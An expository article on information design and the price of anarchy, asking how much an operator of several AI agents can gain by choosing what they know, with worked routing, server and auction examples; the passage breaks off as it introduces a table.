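# How much an operator can gain by choosing what AI agents know, and whether the price of anarchy limits it

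## How information changes what self-interested agents do

Information design is the branch of game theory that studies how far one party can steer others by choosing what they know, without changing their options or rewards. Economists have applied it to prosecutors who must convince a judge, regulators who publish stress tests of banks, and traffic authorities that advise drivers. A company that runs several AI agents (programs, now usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) faces the same kind of problem. It often cannot dictate what each agent does, because each one acts for a different customer or is told to do as well as it can at its own task. But it controls much of what each agent reads about the task and the other agents. The party with that control is the operator, also called the sender, the designer or the mediator in the literature.

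An operator has two agents and two servers. Each agent has one job to run and wants it finished as early as possible. The slow server finishes every job in 60 minutes, however many it is running. The fast server finishes a job in 30 minutes if it runs alone, but takes 60 minutes for each job when two share it. Only the operator knows which server is which, and the agents consider both possibilities equally likely. The best arrangement puts one job on each server, for a total of 90 minutes. If the operator tells both agents which server is fast, neither has a reason to avoid it, since a job takes 30 or 60 minutes there and always 60 on the slow server. Both choose it, and the total is 120 minutes. If the operator tells them nothing, the only useful thing an agent can do is avoid the other agent. The total is 90 minutes if they manage to use different servers, and averages 105 if each tosses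 a coin, because they then choose the same server half the time. Either way, the operator gets a lower total by withholding the fact that both agents would most like to know.

More information cannot hurt an agent that acts alone and chooses optimally, because it can still do whatever it would have done without the information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) cites this result from the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 work. The harm comes from other agents learning the same thing and acting on it. This can also happen with real language models. In a public-goods game with ten identical agents, reported in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), the group did best when no agent could see what any other had done.

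In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace, Project Deal, in which its Claude agents bargained on behalf of about seventy people and closed 186 deals worth more than 4,000 dollars. Erdogan and colleagues use Project Deal to introduce the example of a buyer who hopes to pay 500 dollars for a product but would pay up to 1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use it to push up the price. The market's operator has to decide which agents see this limit, and in how much detail.

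How much can an operator gain by choosing what its agents know? And does the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much a group loses when each member acts in its own interest, limit that gain?

### Games, beliefs and disclosure policies

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a rule that assigns each agent a payoff or a cost for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Choices may be random, as with the coin. When both agents know where the fast server is, both using it is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to the slow server would still wait 60 minutes. One job on each server is also an equilibrium, because the agent on the slow server would gain nothing by moving. The two agents wait a total of 120 minutes in the first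 equilibrium and 90 in the second, so anyone making a claim about what a piece of information achieves has to specify the equilibrium.

The state is the set of facts that affect payoffs and that the operator knows. In the example, it is the location of the fast server. Elsewhere it might be a supplier's reliability, or a fact about one agent that matters to another, such as the buyer's limit of 1,000 dollars. An agent's type is what it privately knows about itself, such as its goal, cost or price limit. Before it hears anything, each agent has a prior belief, which is a probability for every possible state. In the standard models, the operator and the agents share a prior.

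A disclosure policy ("signalling scheme" in the literature) is a rule, possibly random, that determines which messages each agent gets in each state. The extremes are full disclosure, where the operator tells every agent the whole state, and secrecy, where it tells agents nothing beyond what they already know. Under a public policy the operator sends everyone the same message, while under a private one it can send each agent a different message. Under an opt-in policy ("ex-ante private" in the literature), each agent must accept or refuse the operator's recommendations before seeing them.

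On receiving a message, an agent revises its belief by Bayes's rule. Write $p(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, and $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ for the probability that the policy sends message $s$ in that state. The agent's new, or posterior, belief is

$$\Pr(\omega\mid s)=\frac{\pi(s\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\pi(s\mid\omega')\,p(\omega')}.$$

The formula makes sense only if the agent knows $\pi$. In these models, an agent interprets every message by working out in which states the operator's rule would have produced it, and how often.

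That in turn requires the operator to stick to its rule. In Bergemann and Morris (2019), *Information Design*, the operator first picks a disclosure policy and binds itself to it. Chance then determines the state and the agents' types, messages go out according to the policy, and the agents act. The ability to bind oneself in advance is called commitment. It separates this setting from cheap talk, where messages are free to send, unchecked and not binding, and from verifiable messages, which may be incomplete but cannot be false. Bergemann and Morris also divide the situation into a "basic game", which contains the actions, payoffs and prior, and an "information structure", which contains what each agent has learned. The operator can add to the information structure but cannot change the basic game.

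### Persuading a single agent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example with a prosecutor and a judge. The same example works with an operator and one agent. The agent must decide whether to cooperate with a counterparty that is reliable with probability 0.3. It scores 1 for a correct decision (cooperating with a reliable counterparty or refusing an unreliable one) and 0 for a mistake, so it cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to the counterparty being reliable. The operator wants the agent to cooperate in every case.

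Under secrecy the agent is left with its prior of 0.3 and always refuses. Under full disclosure it cooperates exactly when the counterparty is reliable, which is 30% of the time. The operator can do better with a policy that always recommends cooperation when the counterparty is reliable, and recommends it with probability 3/7 when the counterparty is unreliable. Out of 100 counterparties, on average:

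| | Message "cooperate" | Message "refuse" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unreliable | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Agent's posterior belief that the counterparty is reliable | 0.5 | 0 | |

An agent that reads "cooperate" knows that the counterparty is one of 60, of which 30 are reliable. It therefore believes the counterparty is reliable with probability exactly 0.5, which makes cooperating as good a bet as refusing, and it cooperates. The operator gets cooperation 60% of the time without deceiving the agent, which knows that 70% of counterparties are unreliable and that the operator chose the policy to get as much cooperation as possible.

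However, the operator gets all the value of the information it releases, and the agent gains nothing. The agent makes the right decision 70 times in 100, accepting 30 reliable counterparties and refusing 40 unreliable ones. It would also be right 70 times if it had no information and refused everyone. With full disclosure, it would be right all 100 times.

The probability of cooperation cannot exceed 60% because an agent's posterior beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to its prior. In this example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the agent cooperates only at beliefs of 0.5 or above, and does so with overall probability $q$, the average belief is at least $0.5q$. That average must equal 0.3, so $q$ is at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this averaging condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only restriction, so any collection of posteriors that averages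 to the prior can be produced by some disclosure policy. An operator can therefore choose which beliefs to induce first and work out the messages afterwards.

A graph of the operator's payoff against the agent's belief shows the best the operator can do. In the example, the graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from there on. A string stretched over the graph from above runs straight from the origin to the top corner of the step and is flat after that. The string's height at the prior is the operator's best possible payoff, which is 0.6 for a prior of 0.3. If the payoff curve is concave (bulges upwards everywhere), the string lies on it and secrecy is optimal. If the curve is convex (sags everywhere), the string touches it only at the ends, where the agent is certain of the state, and full disclosure is optimal. Most cases of interest are neither, and call for partial disclosure.

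The optimal policy in the example depends on how the agent breaks a tie, since at a belief of exactly 0.5 it has no reason to prefer cooperation. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it then does what the operator prefers. The assumption is older than their paper. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, reports that a Russian school of control theory uses it by default, calls it the benevolence hypothesis, and contrasts it with a "guaranteed" criterion that counts only the worst outcome for the principal. The assumption matters little in this example, because an operator that aimed for a belief of 0.51 would still get cooperation in 0.3/0.51, or about 59%, of cases.

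What the agent already knows matters much more. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, consider a depositor who can leave money in a bank or withdraw it, and a regulator who wants to prevent withdrawals. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Staying pays the depositor some amount $y$ below 1 (here 0.9) if the bank is solvent and −1 if it is not; withdrawing pays 0. When the depositor has no information of its own, the regulator's best policy reduces withdrawals to 10% of the cases in which the bank is insolvent, and to none of the others. If the depositor has private information that is right 70% of the time, even a regulator who knows that information cannot reduce withdrawals below 43% of the insolvent cases. At 82.5% accuracy the minimum is 67%, and a depositor who knows the truth always withdraws from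 an insolvent bank. Very weak information (up to about 53% accuracy) makes no difference, since the depositor would not act on it anyway. An AI agent with a search tool or a record of past dealings resembles the better-informed depositor, and an operator who plans as if the agent knew nothing will overestimate its own influence.

### Several agents: recommendations and obedience

When there are two agents, each has to predict the other, whose behaviour depends on what it has learned. A message therefore affects both what an agent believes about the state and what it believes about the other agents' beliefs, as Mathevet, Perego and Taneva stress in *On Information Design in Games*. Tracking beliefs about beliefs about beliefs would soon become unmanageable.

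Fortunately an operator who can choose any policy at all does not have to. In equilibrium every message leads the agent that receives it to some action (or to a random choice among several), so the operator might as well replace the message by the name of the action. Game theorists call this argument a revelation principle. It reduces every disclosure policy to a rule for recommending actions, on one condition, obedience: following the recommendation must be each agent's best choice given what it has been told. Let $\pi(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\omega)$ be the probability that in state $\omega$ the operator recommends action $a_i$ to agent $i$ and actions $a_{-i}$ to the others, and let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff. The policy is obedient if, for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ it might hear and every alternative $a_i'$,

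$$\sum_{\omega,\,a_{-i}} p(\omega)\,\pi(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\omega)\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega,\,a_{-i}} p(\omega)\,\pi(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\omega)\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega).$$

Both sides use the same probabilities, which cover the states and the other agents' instructions consistent with agent $i$ hearing $a_i$. The sides differ only in the agent's own action, which is $a_i$ on the left and $a_i'$ on the right. If agents have types, the condition must hold separately for each type.

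When agents bear costs instead of earning payoffs, the inequality reverses, and the recommended action must have the lower expected cost. In *The Power of Signaling*, Nachbar and Xu (2020) print the cost condition with the wrong inequality sign, which would require the recommended action to have the highest expected cost. This is a slip, since their verbal definition and examples use the correct condition.

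The two servers illustrate the inequality. Suppose the operator sends one agent to each server at random, without saying which server is fast. An agent told to go left knows that the other has gone right, and still considers the left server equally likely to be fast or slow. It expects to wait 45 minutes if it obeys, the average of 30 and 60, but 60 minutes if it joins the other agent, whether that server is fast or slow. Obeying is therefore better, and the two agents' waits total 90 minutes.

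Bergemann and Morris work through a richer case, in which a government wants two firms to invest. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. Investing pays a firm 0.55 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, not investing pays 0, and a firm that invests gets an additional $\varepsilon$, positive or negative, if the other firm invests as well. In good conditions the government recommends investment to both. The interesting choice is how often it can get away with the same recommendation in bad conditions. Call $b$ the probability that a given firm hears "invest" when conditions are bad, and $r$ the probability that both do. Obedience then comes down to

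$$b\le 0.55+(1+r)\,\varepsilon .$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, neither firm's payoff depends on what the other does, and $b$ can reach 55%, as it would for a single firm. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, investing is more attractive to each firm if the other also invests. The government then wants $r$ as high as possible, so it always gives both firms the same message, and $b$ rises to 72%. When $\varepsilon$ is −0.05, investing is less attractive if the other firm also invests. The government then does best never to recommend investment to both firms in bad conditions. It picks one of them at random, and $b$ is 50%. An agent's willingness to follow advice thus depends on what it thinks the others have heard, and an operator can exploit this by sending agents the same message or different ones.

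A recommendation rule that satisfies obedience is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris (2016) introduced the concept in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* and proved that a game's Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that disclosure can produce. This set does not depend on what the operator wants, so one can first find the attainable outcomes and then choose the best of them. Because the probabilities $\pi$ enter the obedience condition linearly, the best choice is the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. As in the depositor example, giving the agents more information of their own, in a sense that Bergemann and Morris make precise for many players, shrinks the set of attainable outcomes in every game.

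The theorem guarantees that the agents have an equilibrium in which they follow the recommendations, but they may have others. The two agents who hear "left" and "right" could both ignore the operator and toss coins. If one tosses a coin, the other does equally well on either server, so neither has a reason to change, and the total goes back to an average of 105 minutes. Bergemann and Morris assume for most of their survey that the operator can select the equilibrium it prefers. Mathevet and colleagues also solve an investment game under the adversarial assumption that agents play the equilibrium that is worst for the operator. Relying on the favourable assumption is risky for an operator with real agents, unless it has watched how they play.

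### What self-interest costs

Welfare measures the group's result and is the sum of the agents' payoffs, or the negative of the sum of their costs. The first-best is the highest welfare possible in a given state if the agents did as the operator wished. The price of anarchy is the ratio between welfare (or cost) in the worst equilibrium and the first-best.

The classic illustration is due to the economist Arthur Pigou, who published it in 1920. A large number of drivers, each too small to affect traffic alone, want to get from one town to another. There are two roads. The first always takes one hour. The second takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers who use it. As long as anyone is on the first road, the second is quicker, so drivers keep switching until everybody is on the second road and everybody takes an hour. The average cost at this equilibrium is 1. If an authority could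 instead assign drivers to roads, with a fraction $x$ on the second, the average would be

$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1 ,$$

which is smallest at $x=1/2$. Half the drivers then take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, for an average of 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Nobody is worse off in the second arrangement than in the first, yet it falls apart without the authority, because each driver on the slow road would save almost half an hour by switching.

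The two-server example is Pigou's road example with only two drivers. The worst equilibrium under full disclosure takes 120 minutes in total and the first-best takes 90, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3. With only two jobs, however, putting one on each server is also an equilibrium, and it attains the first-best. The price of stability, which *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* (Hoefer, 2019) defines as the same ratio for the best equilibrium, is therefore 1 for the servers. On Pigou's roads, with a large crowd of drivers, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so both ratios are 4/3.

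How large can the price of anarchy get? For a crowd of tiny agents on any network of roads, with travel times that rise in a straight line with traffic, 4/3 is the maximum. For a finite number of agents, each with a load that the others notice, the maximum is 5/2; Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, derives both figures. An operator with a handful of agents should have the second in mind. Steeper congestion makes things worse. Nachbar and Xu give a formula for variants of Pigou's example in which the second road takes $x^{\alpha}$ hours. It simplifies to

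$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha\,(\alpha+1)^{-(1+1/\alpha)}}.$$

This gives 4/3 at $\alpha=1$, about 1.6 at $\alpha=2$ and about 3.5 at $\alpha=10$, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. A server that responds quickly until it is nearly full and then slows sharply is closer to the $\alpha=10$ case than to the $\alpha=1$ case.

When agents earn payoffs instead of bearing costs, the worst equilibrium gives less than the first-best, so the price of anarchy lies between 0 and 1. A price of anarchy of 0.5 means that the agents get half of the first-best payoff in the worst equilibrium. The gain factor is how many times better one policy does than another, and it is always at least 1, which makes the two kinds of game easier to compare. For costs, it is the old cost divided by the new one, and for payoffs, it is the new payoff divided by the old one. Nachbar and Xu call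 the same quantity the "power of signaling", but for payoffs they use its inverse, which is at most 1.

In the prosecutor's example, as retold here, the operator's best policy has a gain factor of 2 over full disclosure (60% against 30%). In the server example, comparing worst equilibria, secrecy has a gain factor of 120/105, or about 1.14, over full disclosure. If the agents follow the operator's recommendations, the gain factor rises to 120/90, or 4/3, which equals the price of anarchy. It can't be higher because no message can bring the total below 90 minutes. The price of anarchy is defined for games in which everybody knows the state, without reference to messages or beliefs, but Nachbar and Xu proved that it caps the gain over full disclosure whenever the operator's aim is the agents' welfare.

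## Why the price of anarchy caps the gain over full disclosure

Once the agents know the state, they face an ordinary game, and each state's game has its own price of anarchy. The largest of these ratios is $r$. Nachbar and Xu proved that no disclosure policy's gain factor over full disclosure exceeds $r$, provided the operator wants to maximise welfare and no cost is negative. The result covers public, private and opt-in policies. When agents earn payoffs rather than incur costs, the worst price of anarchy is the smallest one, and the cap is 1 divided by it. Nachbar and Xu credit Massicot and Langbort with noticing the connection in 2018, for public messages in one kind of traffic game.

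### The proof

Let $C^*(\omega)$ be the first-best total cost in state $\omega$, and $C_{\text{eq}}(\omega)$ the total cost of the worst equilibrium when everyone knows the state is $\omega$. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost under a disclosure policy $\pi$.

Whatever messages the agents receive, they end up taking some combination of actions, and no combination costs less than the first-best. Averaging over the states gives

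$$C(\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,C^*(\omega).$$

Under full disclosure the agents play an equilibrium of the game they are in, which costs at most $r$ times the first-best in that state. Therefore

$$C(\text{full disclosure})\;\le\;\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,C_{\text{eq}}(\omega)\;\le\; r\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,C^*(\omega).$$

Dividing the second line by the first leaves

$$\frac{C(\text{full disclosure})}{C(\pi)}\;\le\; r .$$

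For payoffs, the same argument holds with the inequalities reversed. The result also supports recommending full disclosure, because an operator that tells everyone everything is within a factor $r$ of the best policy without having to compute anything or know how likely each state is.

### What the proof needs

The cap applies only if the operator's goal is welfare, because the price of anarchy measures only the distance to the best welfare. An operator that wants revenue, or cooperation in every case as in the prosecutor example, can gain more than $r$.

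The second line requires non-negative costs, because replacing each state's own ratio by the largest one raises the bound only if the first-best cost it multiplies is not negative. The ratio also has a more general flaw, which *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) points out. Adding a constant to every cost changes the ratio without changing anyone's incentives. Suppose that every job in the server example must first spend 60 minutes loading data, whichever server it uses. The agents' choices stay the same, and coordination still saves 30 minutes, but the totals become 240 and 210 minutes and the ratio drops from 4/3 to 8/7. If agents can make losses as well as profits, as trading agents can, the operator should use a difference instead of a ratio. No policy saves more than the expected cost under full disclosure minus the expected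 first-best cost, even if some costs are negative.

The cap also assumes that the agents play an equilibrium under full disclosure, which requires that they believe what the operator tells them or can check it. If they do worse than the worst equilibrium, another policy might improve on full disclosure by more than $r$. An operator that has already run its agents under full disclosure does not need this assumption. The cost it measured, divided by the expected first-best cost, caps the gain from any other policy with those agents, however irrational they are.

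### What the proof never uses

The proof uses neither Bayes's rule nor obedience. Nachbar and Xu note that the lower bound on cost holds "regardless of how players act in the scheme", so it holds even if the agents misread or ignore the messages.

The operator could also lie. In the server example, it could tell one agent that the left server is fast and the other that the right one is. If both believe it, they go to different servers and the total is 90 minutes, although one of them waits 60 minutes instead of the 30 it expected. An honest recommendation achieves the same total, and no lie or direct order can lower it. The theorem thus limits the value of any kind of control over the agents' actions, including choosing what they know. It limits only total welfare, so a lie can still benefit one agent while harming another.

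### A sharper cap from averaging

The largest ratio may come from a state in which travel times are short. Suppose all times on Pigou's two roads are multiplied by four. The first road then takes 4 hours, and the second takes $4x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. On an ordinary day everyone takes the second road and the average trip takes 4 hours, while the first-best average is 3 hours. When it snows, every trip takes 9 hours, however the drivers split between the roads. Snow and ordinary days are equally likely.

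| | Equilibrium cost | First-best cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4 | 3 | 4/3 |
| Snow | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6 | 13/12 |

The worst state gives a cap of 4/3. But full disclosure costs 6.5 hours on average and nothing can cost less than 6, so no policy has a gain factor above 13/12, or about 1.08. The general form comes from the same proof if one stops before bringing in $r$:

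$$\frac{C(\text{full disclosure})}{C(\pi)}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,C_{\text{eq}}(\omega)}{\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,C^*(\omega)} .$$

The right-hand side is an average of the states' ratios, weighted by each state's share of the expected first-best cost. Snow accounts for three quarters of that cost here, so its ratio pulls the cap close to 1. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) also defines the price of anarchy as a ratio of expectations, for games in which agents do not know each other's types.

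An honest operator cannot reach even 13/12 on these roads. If a driver thinks there is any chance of an ordinary day, the second road is the better choice unless everybody is on it, and no honest message can rule out an ordinary day when the day is in fact ordinary. A dishonest operator could announce snow every day. Drivers who believed it would not care which road they took, and if they happened to split evenly, the average would fall to 6 hours, which reaches the cap exactly.

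In simple networks, the operator often gains nothing over full disclosure. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (2022) shows that when all drivers share an origin and a destination, full disclosure is always an optimal public policy if and only if the network is series-parallel, meaning it can be built by joining roads end to end or side by side. A network with a shortcut between two routes is not series-parallel. If the shortcut takes no time in one state and is slow in the other, the average travel time is 7/4 under full disclosure and 3/2 under secrecy.

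### Which equilibrium the agents reach

If the agents reach the best equilibrium under full disclosure instead of the worst, the second line of the proof still holds if we replace the price of anarchy with the price of stability. The cap is then the largest price of stability among the states, or its averaged version.

This can remove the gain altogether. The two servers have a price of stability of 1, so if the agents already split up when they know which server is fast, no policy can improve on telling them. Recommendations improve on the worst equilibrium by a factor of 4/3 because they coordinate the agents. An operator could get the same 90 minutes without hiding anything by announcing which server is fast and suggesting which agents should use each one.

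Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives an example in which the operator has no information to withhold. Four agents choose among six identical servers, and each tries to minimize its load, which is the number of jobs on its server. If they all choose different servers, which is an equilibrium, each has a load of 1. If each picks a server at random, which is also an equilibrium, each has an average load of 3/2. The cap is therefore 1 or 3/2, depending on which equilibrium the agents would reach on their own. Before investing in a disclosure policy, an operator should find out whether its agents only need to be told who goes where.

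### Standard values

Bounds on the price of anarchy usually cover a whole class of games, so they apply even if the operator knows little about the particular game its agents play. "Affine" in the table means that the cost of a resource is $ax+b$ when $x$ agents use it, where $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative.

| Class of games | Worst price of anarchy | Largest possible gain factor | Largest possible improvement |
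|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a crowd of tiny agents, affine costs | 4/3 | 4/3 | Cost falls by 25% |
| Congestion games with finitely many agents of equal size, affine costs | 5/2 | 5/2 | Cost falls by 60% |
| Valid utility games | 1/2 | 2 | Payoff doubles |

In a congestion game, each agent picks a set of resources, and the cost of each resource depends on how many agents use it. If the agents' loads differ in size, the bound on the price of anarchy rises from 5/2 to about 2.62.

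Valid utility games describe agents that jointly cover something, such as firms deciding where to build facilities. The group's value depends on what the agents cover together, and each addition is worth less the more they already cover. Each agent earns at least what the group would lose without it, and the payoffs together do not exceed the group's value. One example is a team of research agents that search different sources, where each is rewarded for what only it has found. If such a team knows the state and reaches an equilibrium, it gets at least half of the first-best value, so no disclosure policy can more than double what the team gets under full disclosure.

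The condition on $b$ is easy to overlook, because a line can have a negative intercept even when every actual cost is positive. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs one second for its first task and two for every later one, because it must reset in between, so $x$ tasks take $2x-1$ seconds. They prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit if such lines are allowed. Suppose that two agents each send one job to either of two identical servers, and that a job takes 1 second alone and 101 seconds if it shares a server, which is the line $100x-99$. The first-best total is 2 seconds, with one job on each server. If both agents choose by tossing a coin, which is an equilibrium, each expects to wait 51 seconds, so the expected total is 102 seconds and the ratio is 51. An operator that fits straight lines to measured delays should check that no intercept is negative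 before relying on the 5/2 bound.

Spare capacity lowers the cap. Roughgarden's *The Price of Anarchy* gives a bound of $\tfrac12(1+1/\sqrt{\beta})$ for networks with queueing delays when a fraction $\beta$ of every link stays unused. The bound is about 2.1 with 10% spare capacity and 1.5 with 25%.

### Smoothness, and agents that learn

Real agents may never settle into an equilibrium. Many bounds on the price of anarchy hold anyway, and the reason lies in how researchers prove them. Let $C_i$ be agent $i$'s cost and $C$ the total. Roughgarden calls a game smooth, with parameters $\lambda$ and $\mu$, if any pair of outcomes $s$ and $s^*$ satisfies

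$$\lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,C(s)\;\ge\;\sum_i C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i}).$$

The right side adds up each agent's cost when it alone switches from its action in $s$ to its action in $s^*$. A small $\mu$ means that agents interfere little with each other.

Now let $s$ be an equilibrium and $s^*$ the first-best. No agent gains by switching alone, so the total cost $C(s)$ is at most the right-hand side, and hence at most $\lambda C(s^*)+\mu C(s)$. Rearranging gives

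$$C(s)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*).$$

Affine congestion games are smooth with $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$. Let $y$ agents use a resource in the first-best and $z$ use it in equilibrium. If one of the $y$ agents switches to its first-best choice while the others keep their equilibrium choices, it finds at most $z+1$ users on the resource, counting itself. Over the $y$ agents, these counts add up to at most $y(z+1)$. The inequality $y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2$ holds for all non-negative integers $y$ and $z$, and summing it over the resources proves smoothness. The bound is then $\tfrac53\div\tfrac23=\tfrac52$.

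This proof uses equilibrium only once, to show that no agent would do better by switching to its own first-best action. An agent that learns can satisfy the same condition on average. It has no regret if, over many rounds, its average cost approaches or falls below that of the best single action it could have repeated throughout. Simple learning algorithms guarantee this without any knowledge of the other agents' goals. If every agent has no regret, averaging the inequality over the rounds gives the same bound, plus an error that shrinks to zero, even if the agents' behavior never converges. When the state varies from round to round, the first-best action can vary too, so each agent must have no regret within each state separately.

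The bound also loosens only gradually when agents make small mistakes. If no agent could cut its cost by more than a factor of 1.1 by switching strategies, the bound for affine congestion games rises from 5/2 to about 2.9.

Some bounds do not extend in this way. When each agent chooses one server and the servers have affine costs, the price of anarchy is exactly 4/3 over equilibria in which no agent randomises, but higher if agents may randomise. In games where agents build a network together, one agent changing its choice can split the network and make the cost infinite, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ exist.

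Private types are a further complication, because an operator cannot disclose types it does not know. Roughgarden's 2014 paper extends smoothness bounds to games with private types, under a slightly stronger definition of smoothness, if the types are statistically independent. There is no general extension to correlated types. For example, when bidders with diminishing returns compete for several goods in simultaneous second-price auctions, welfare is guaranteed to be at least half of the first-best if types are independent, but with correlated types the guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of goods grows.

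### Whether AI agents behave as the bounds assume

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested language models of that time in repeated decisions and games. In most cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as the theory requires, but they also found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that agents which predict their opponents from past play, and respond well to those predictions, eventually play a Nash equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game. It also reports experiments on Qwen 3.5-27B in five such games. Agents in a repeated game may cooperate for fear of later retaliation, so its equilibria can differ from those of a single round. A price of anarchy computed for one round may therefore not apply.

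Agents that overreact can do much worse than any equilibrium. If two identical roads each take $x^p$ hours when a fraction $x$ of drivers use them, and every driver moves each day to the road that was empty the day before, then every trip takes an hour. An even split would take $(1/2)^p$ hours, so the ratio is $2^p$, or 16 at $p=4$. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning rules produce inefficiency of this size in symmetric networks if the agents respond strongly to the delays they experience. This doesn't contradict the result about regret, because a driver who stayed on one road would have it to themselves every other day. But the price of anarchy doesn't cap the gain with agents like these, because a policy that stopped the swings could improve on full disclosure by far more.

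Learning can also lead agents away from the worst equilibria. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove that whenever a game attains the worst price of anarchy in its class, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its first-best action. They infer that such games are probably rare, and that agents can avoid the bad equilibrium by randomising when they are indifferent. They measure how strongly agents prefer their equilibrium actions with a stability margin $S$, which is the extra cost to each agent of switching alone to its first-best action, summed over agents and divided by the total equilibrium cost. They cite an earlier bound on the price of anarchy of $\lambda/(1-\mu+S)$, or 1 if that is larger. For affine costs, this bound falls from 5/2 at $S=0$ to 5/3 at $S=1/3$, and their own method gives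 lower values in some cases.

In the server example too, sharing the fast server is an equilibrium only because the wait is then the same on both servers. If the slow server took 59 minutes instead of 60, the only equilibrium with both agents behaving alike would be a random one, in which each agent uses the fast server 29 times out of 30 and the total averages 118 minutes, against a first-best of 89. The price of anarchy would hardly change. Yet Piliouras and colleagues show that random equilibria of this kind are almost always unstable in congestion games, so agents that keep adjusting towards whatever works better will drift away from them, here towards one job on each server. They find the same instability in the textbook games that establish the 5/2. A class-wide price of anarchy is therefore a safe upper limit on the gain from a disclosure policy when agents learn in small steps, but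 probably a poor forecast of that gain.

### Auctions among AI agents

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Welfare, including the seller's revenue, equals the winner's value for the item, because the payment only moves money from the winner to the seller. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) shows that if every bidder knows all the values, the bidder that values the item most wins it in every Nash or correlated equilibrium. The cap over full disclosure is then 1, so no policy can raise welfare above its level under full disclosure. If bidders are only assumed to have no regret, welfare can fall to 81% of the highest value when they never bid above their own value, and to 63% when they do, which caps the gain at a factor of about 1.23 in the first case and 1.58 in the second.

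Bidders usually know only their own values. They bid below those values to make a profit, so the bidder with the highest value may bid too low and lose. Every equilibrium achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the first-best, or about 63%, and at least $1-1/e^2$, or about 86%, if the values are independent. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proves that these guarantees are no higher for the best equilibrium, so an operator cannot count on improving them by selecting a good equilibrium. The first step of the ceiling proof works from any starting point, so these figures cap the gain from telling bidders more than their own values at factors of about 1.58 and 1.16. In most games, the gain over secrecy has no such cap.

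*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies these bounds to markets in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. An agent's value is its expected reward minus its running cost. The paper proves that the guarantee improves when strong agents have close rivals. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at half the average top value or more, the guaranteed share rises from 63% to 82%.

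They then simulated such a market with 110 models and more than 30,000 prompts, estimating values from recorded answers and computing the bids with an equilibrium solver instead of asking the models to bid. The auction reached 99.2% of the first-best in a typical equilibrium and 98.8% in one chosen to be bad, while their theorem guaranteed 79.9%. The guarantee alone would allow a gain factor of up to 1.25, but the simulated result allows only 1.01, so managing what the bidders know would add almost nothing to welfare in that market. The possible gain was larger in a small market with one strong general model and three weak or specialised ones, where the bad equilibrium lost 5.1% of the first-best. Replacing one of the weak models with a second strong one cut the loss to 0.8%.

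## What public, private and opt-in messages can each achieve

Nachbar and Xu prove that some disclosure policies reach the upper limit on the gain. For any ratio $r$ of at least 1, they construct games whose price of anarchy is $r$ and in which a policy improves on full disclosure by exactly that factor. Private messages give the operator more policies to choose from than public ones, because a private policy can also send everyone the same message. Opt-in policies widen the choice again, because recommendations that agents would follow after reading them also pass the easier opt-in test. Each widening can improve the outcome by a factor of $r$. Within a single game, however, the successive gains multiply to at most $r$, so private messages cannot add anything if public ones already reach the limit.

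The three routing games are variants of Pigou's two-road example. In each game, two states are equally likely, each agent has a negligible effect on traffic, and one road takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the agents use it. In both states, as in Pigou's example, each trip takes an hour if everyone knows the state, and trips average 45 minutes under the first-best routing, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. The table gives the average trip time in minutes.

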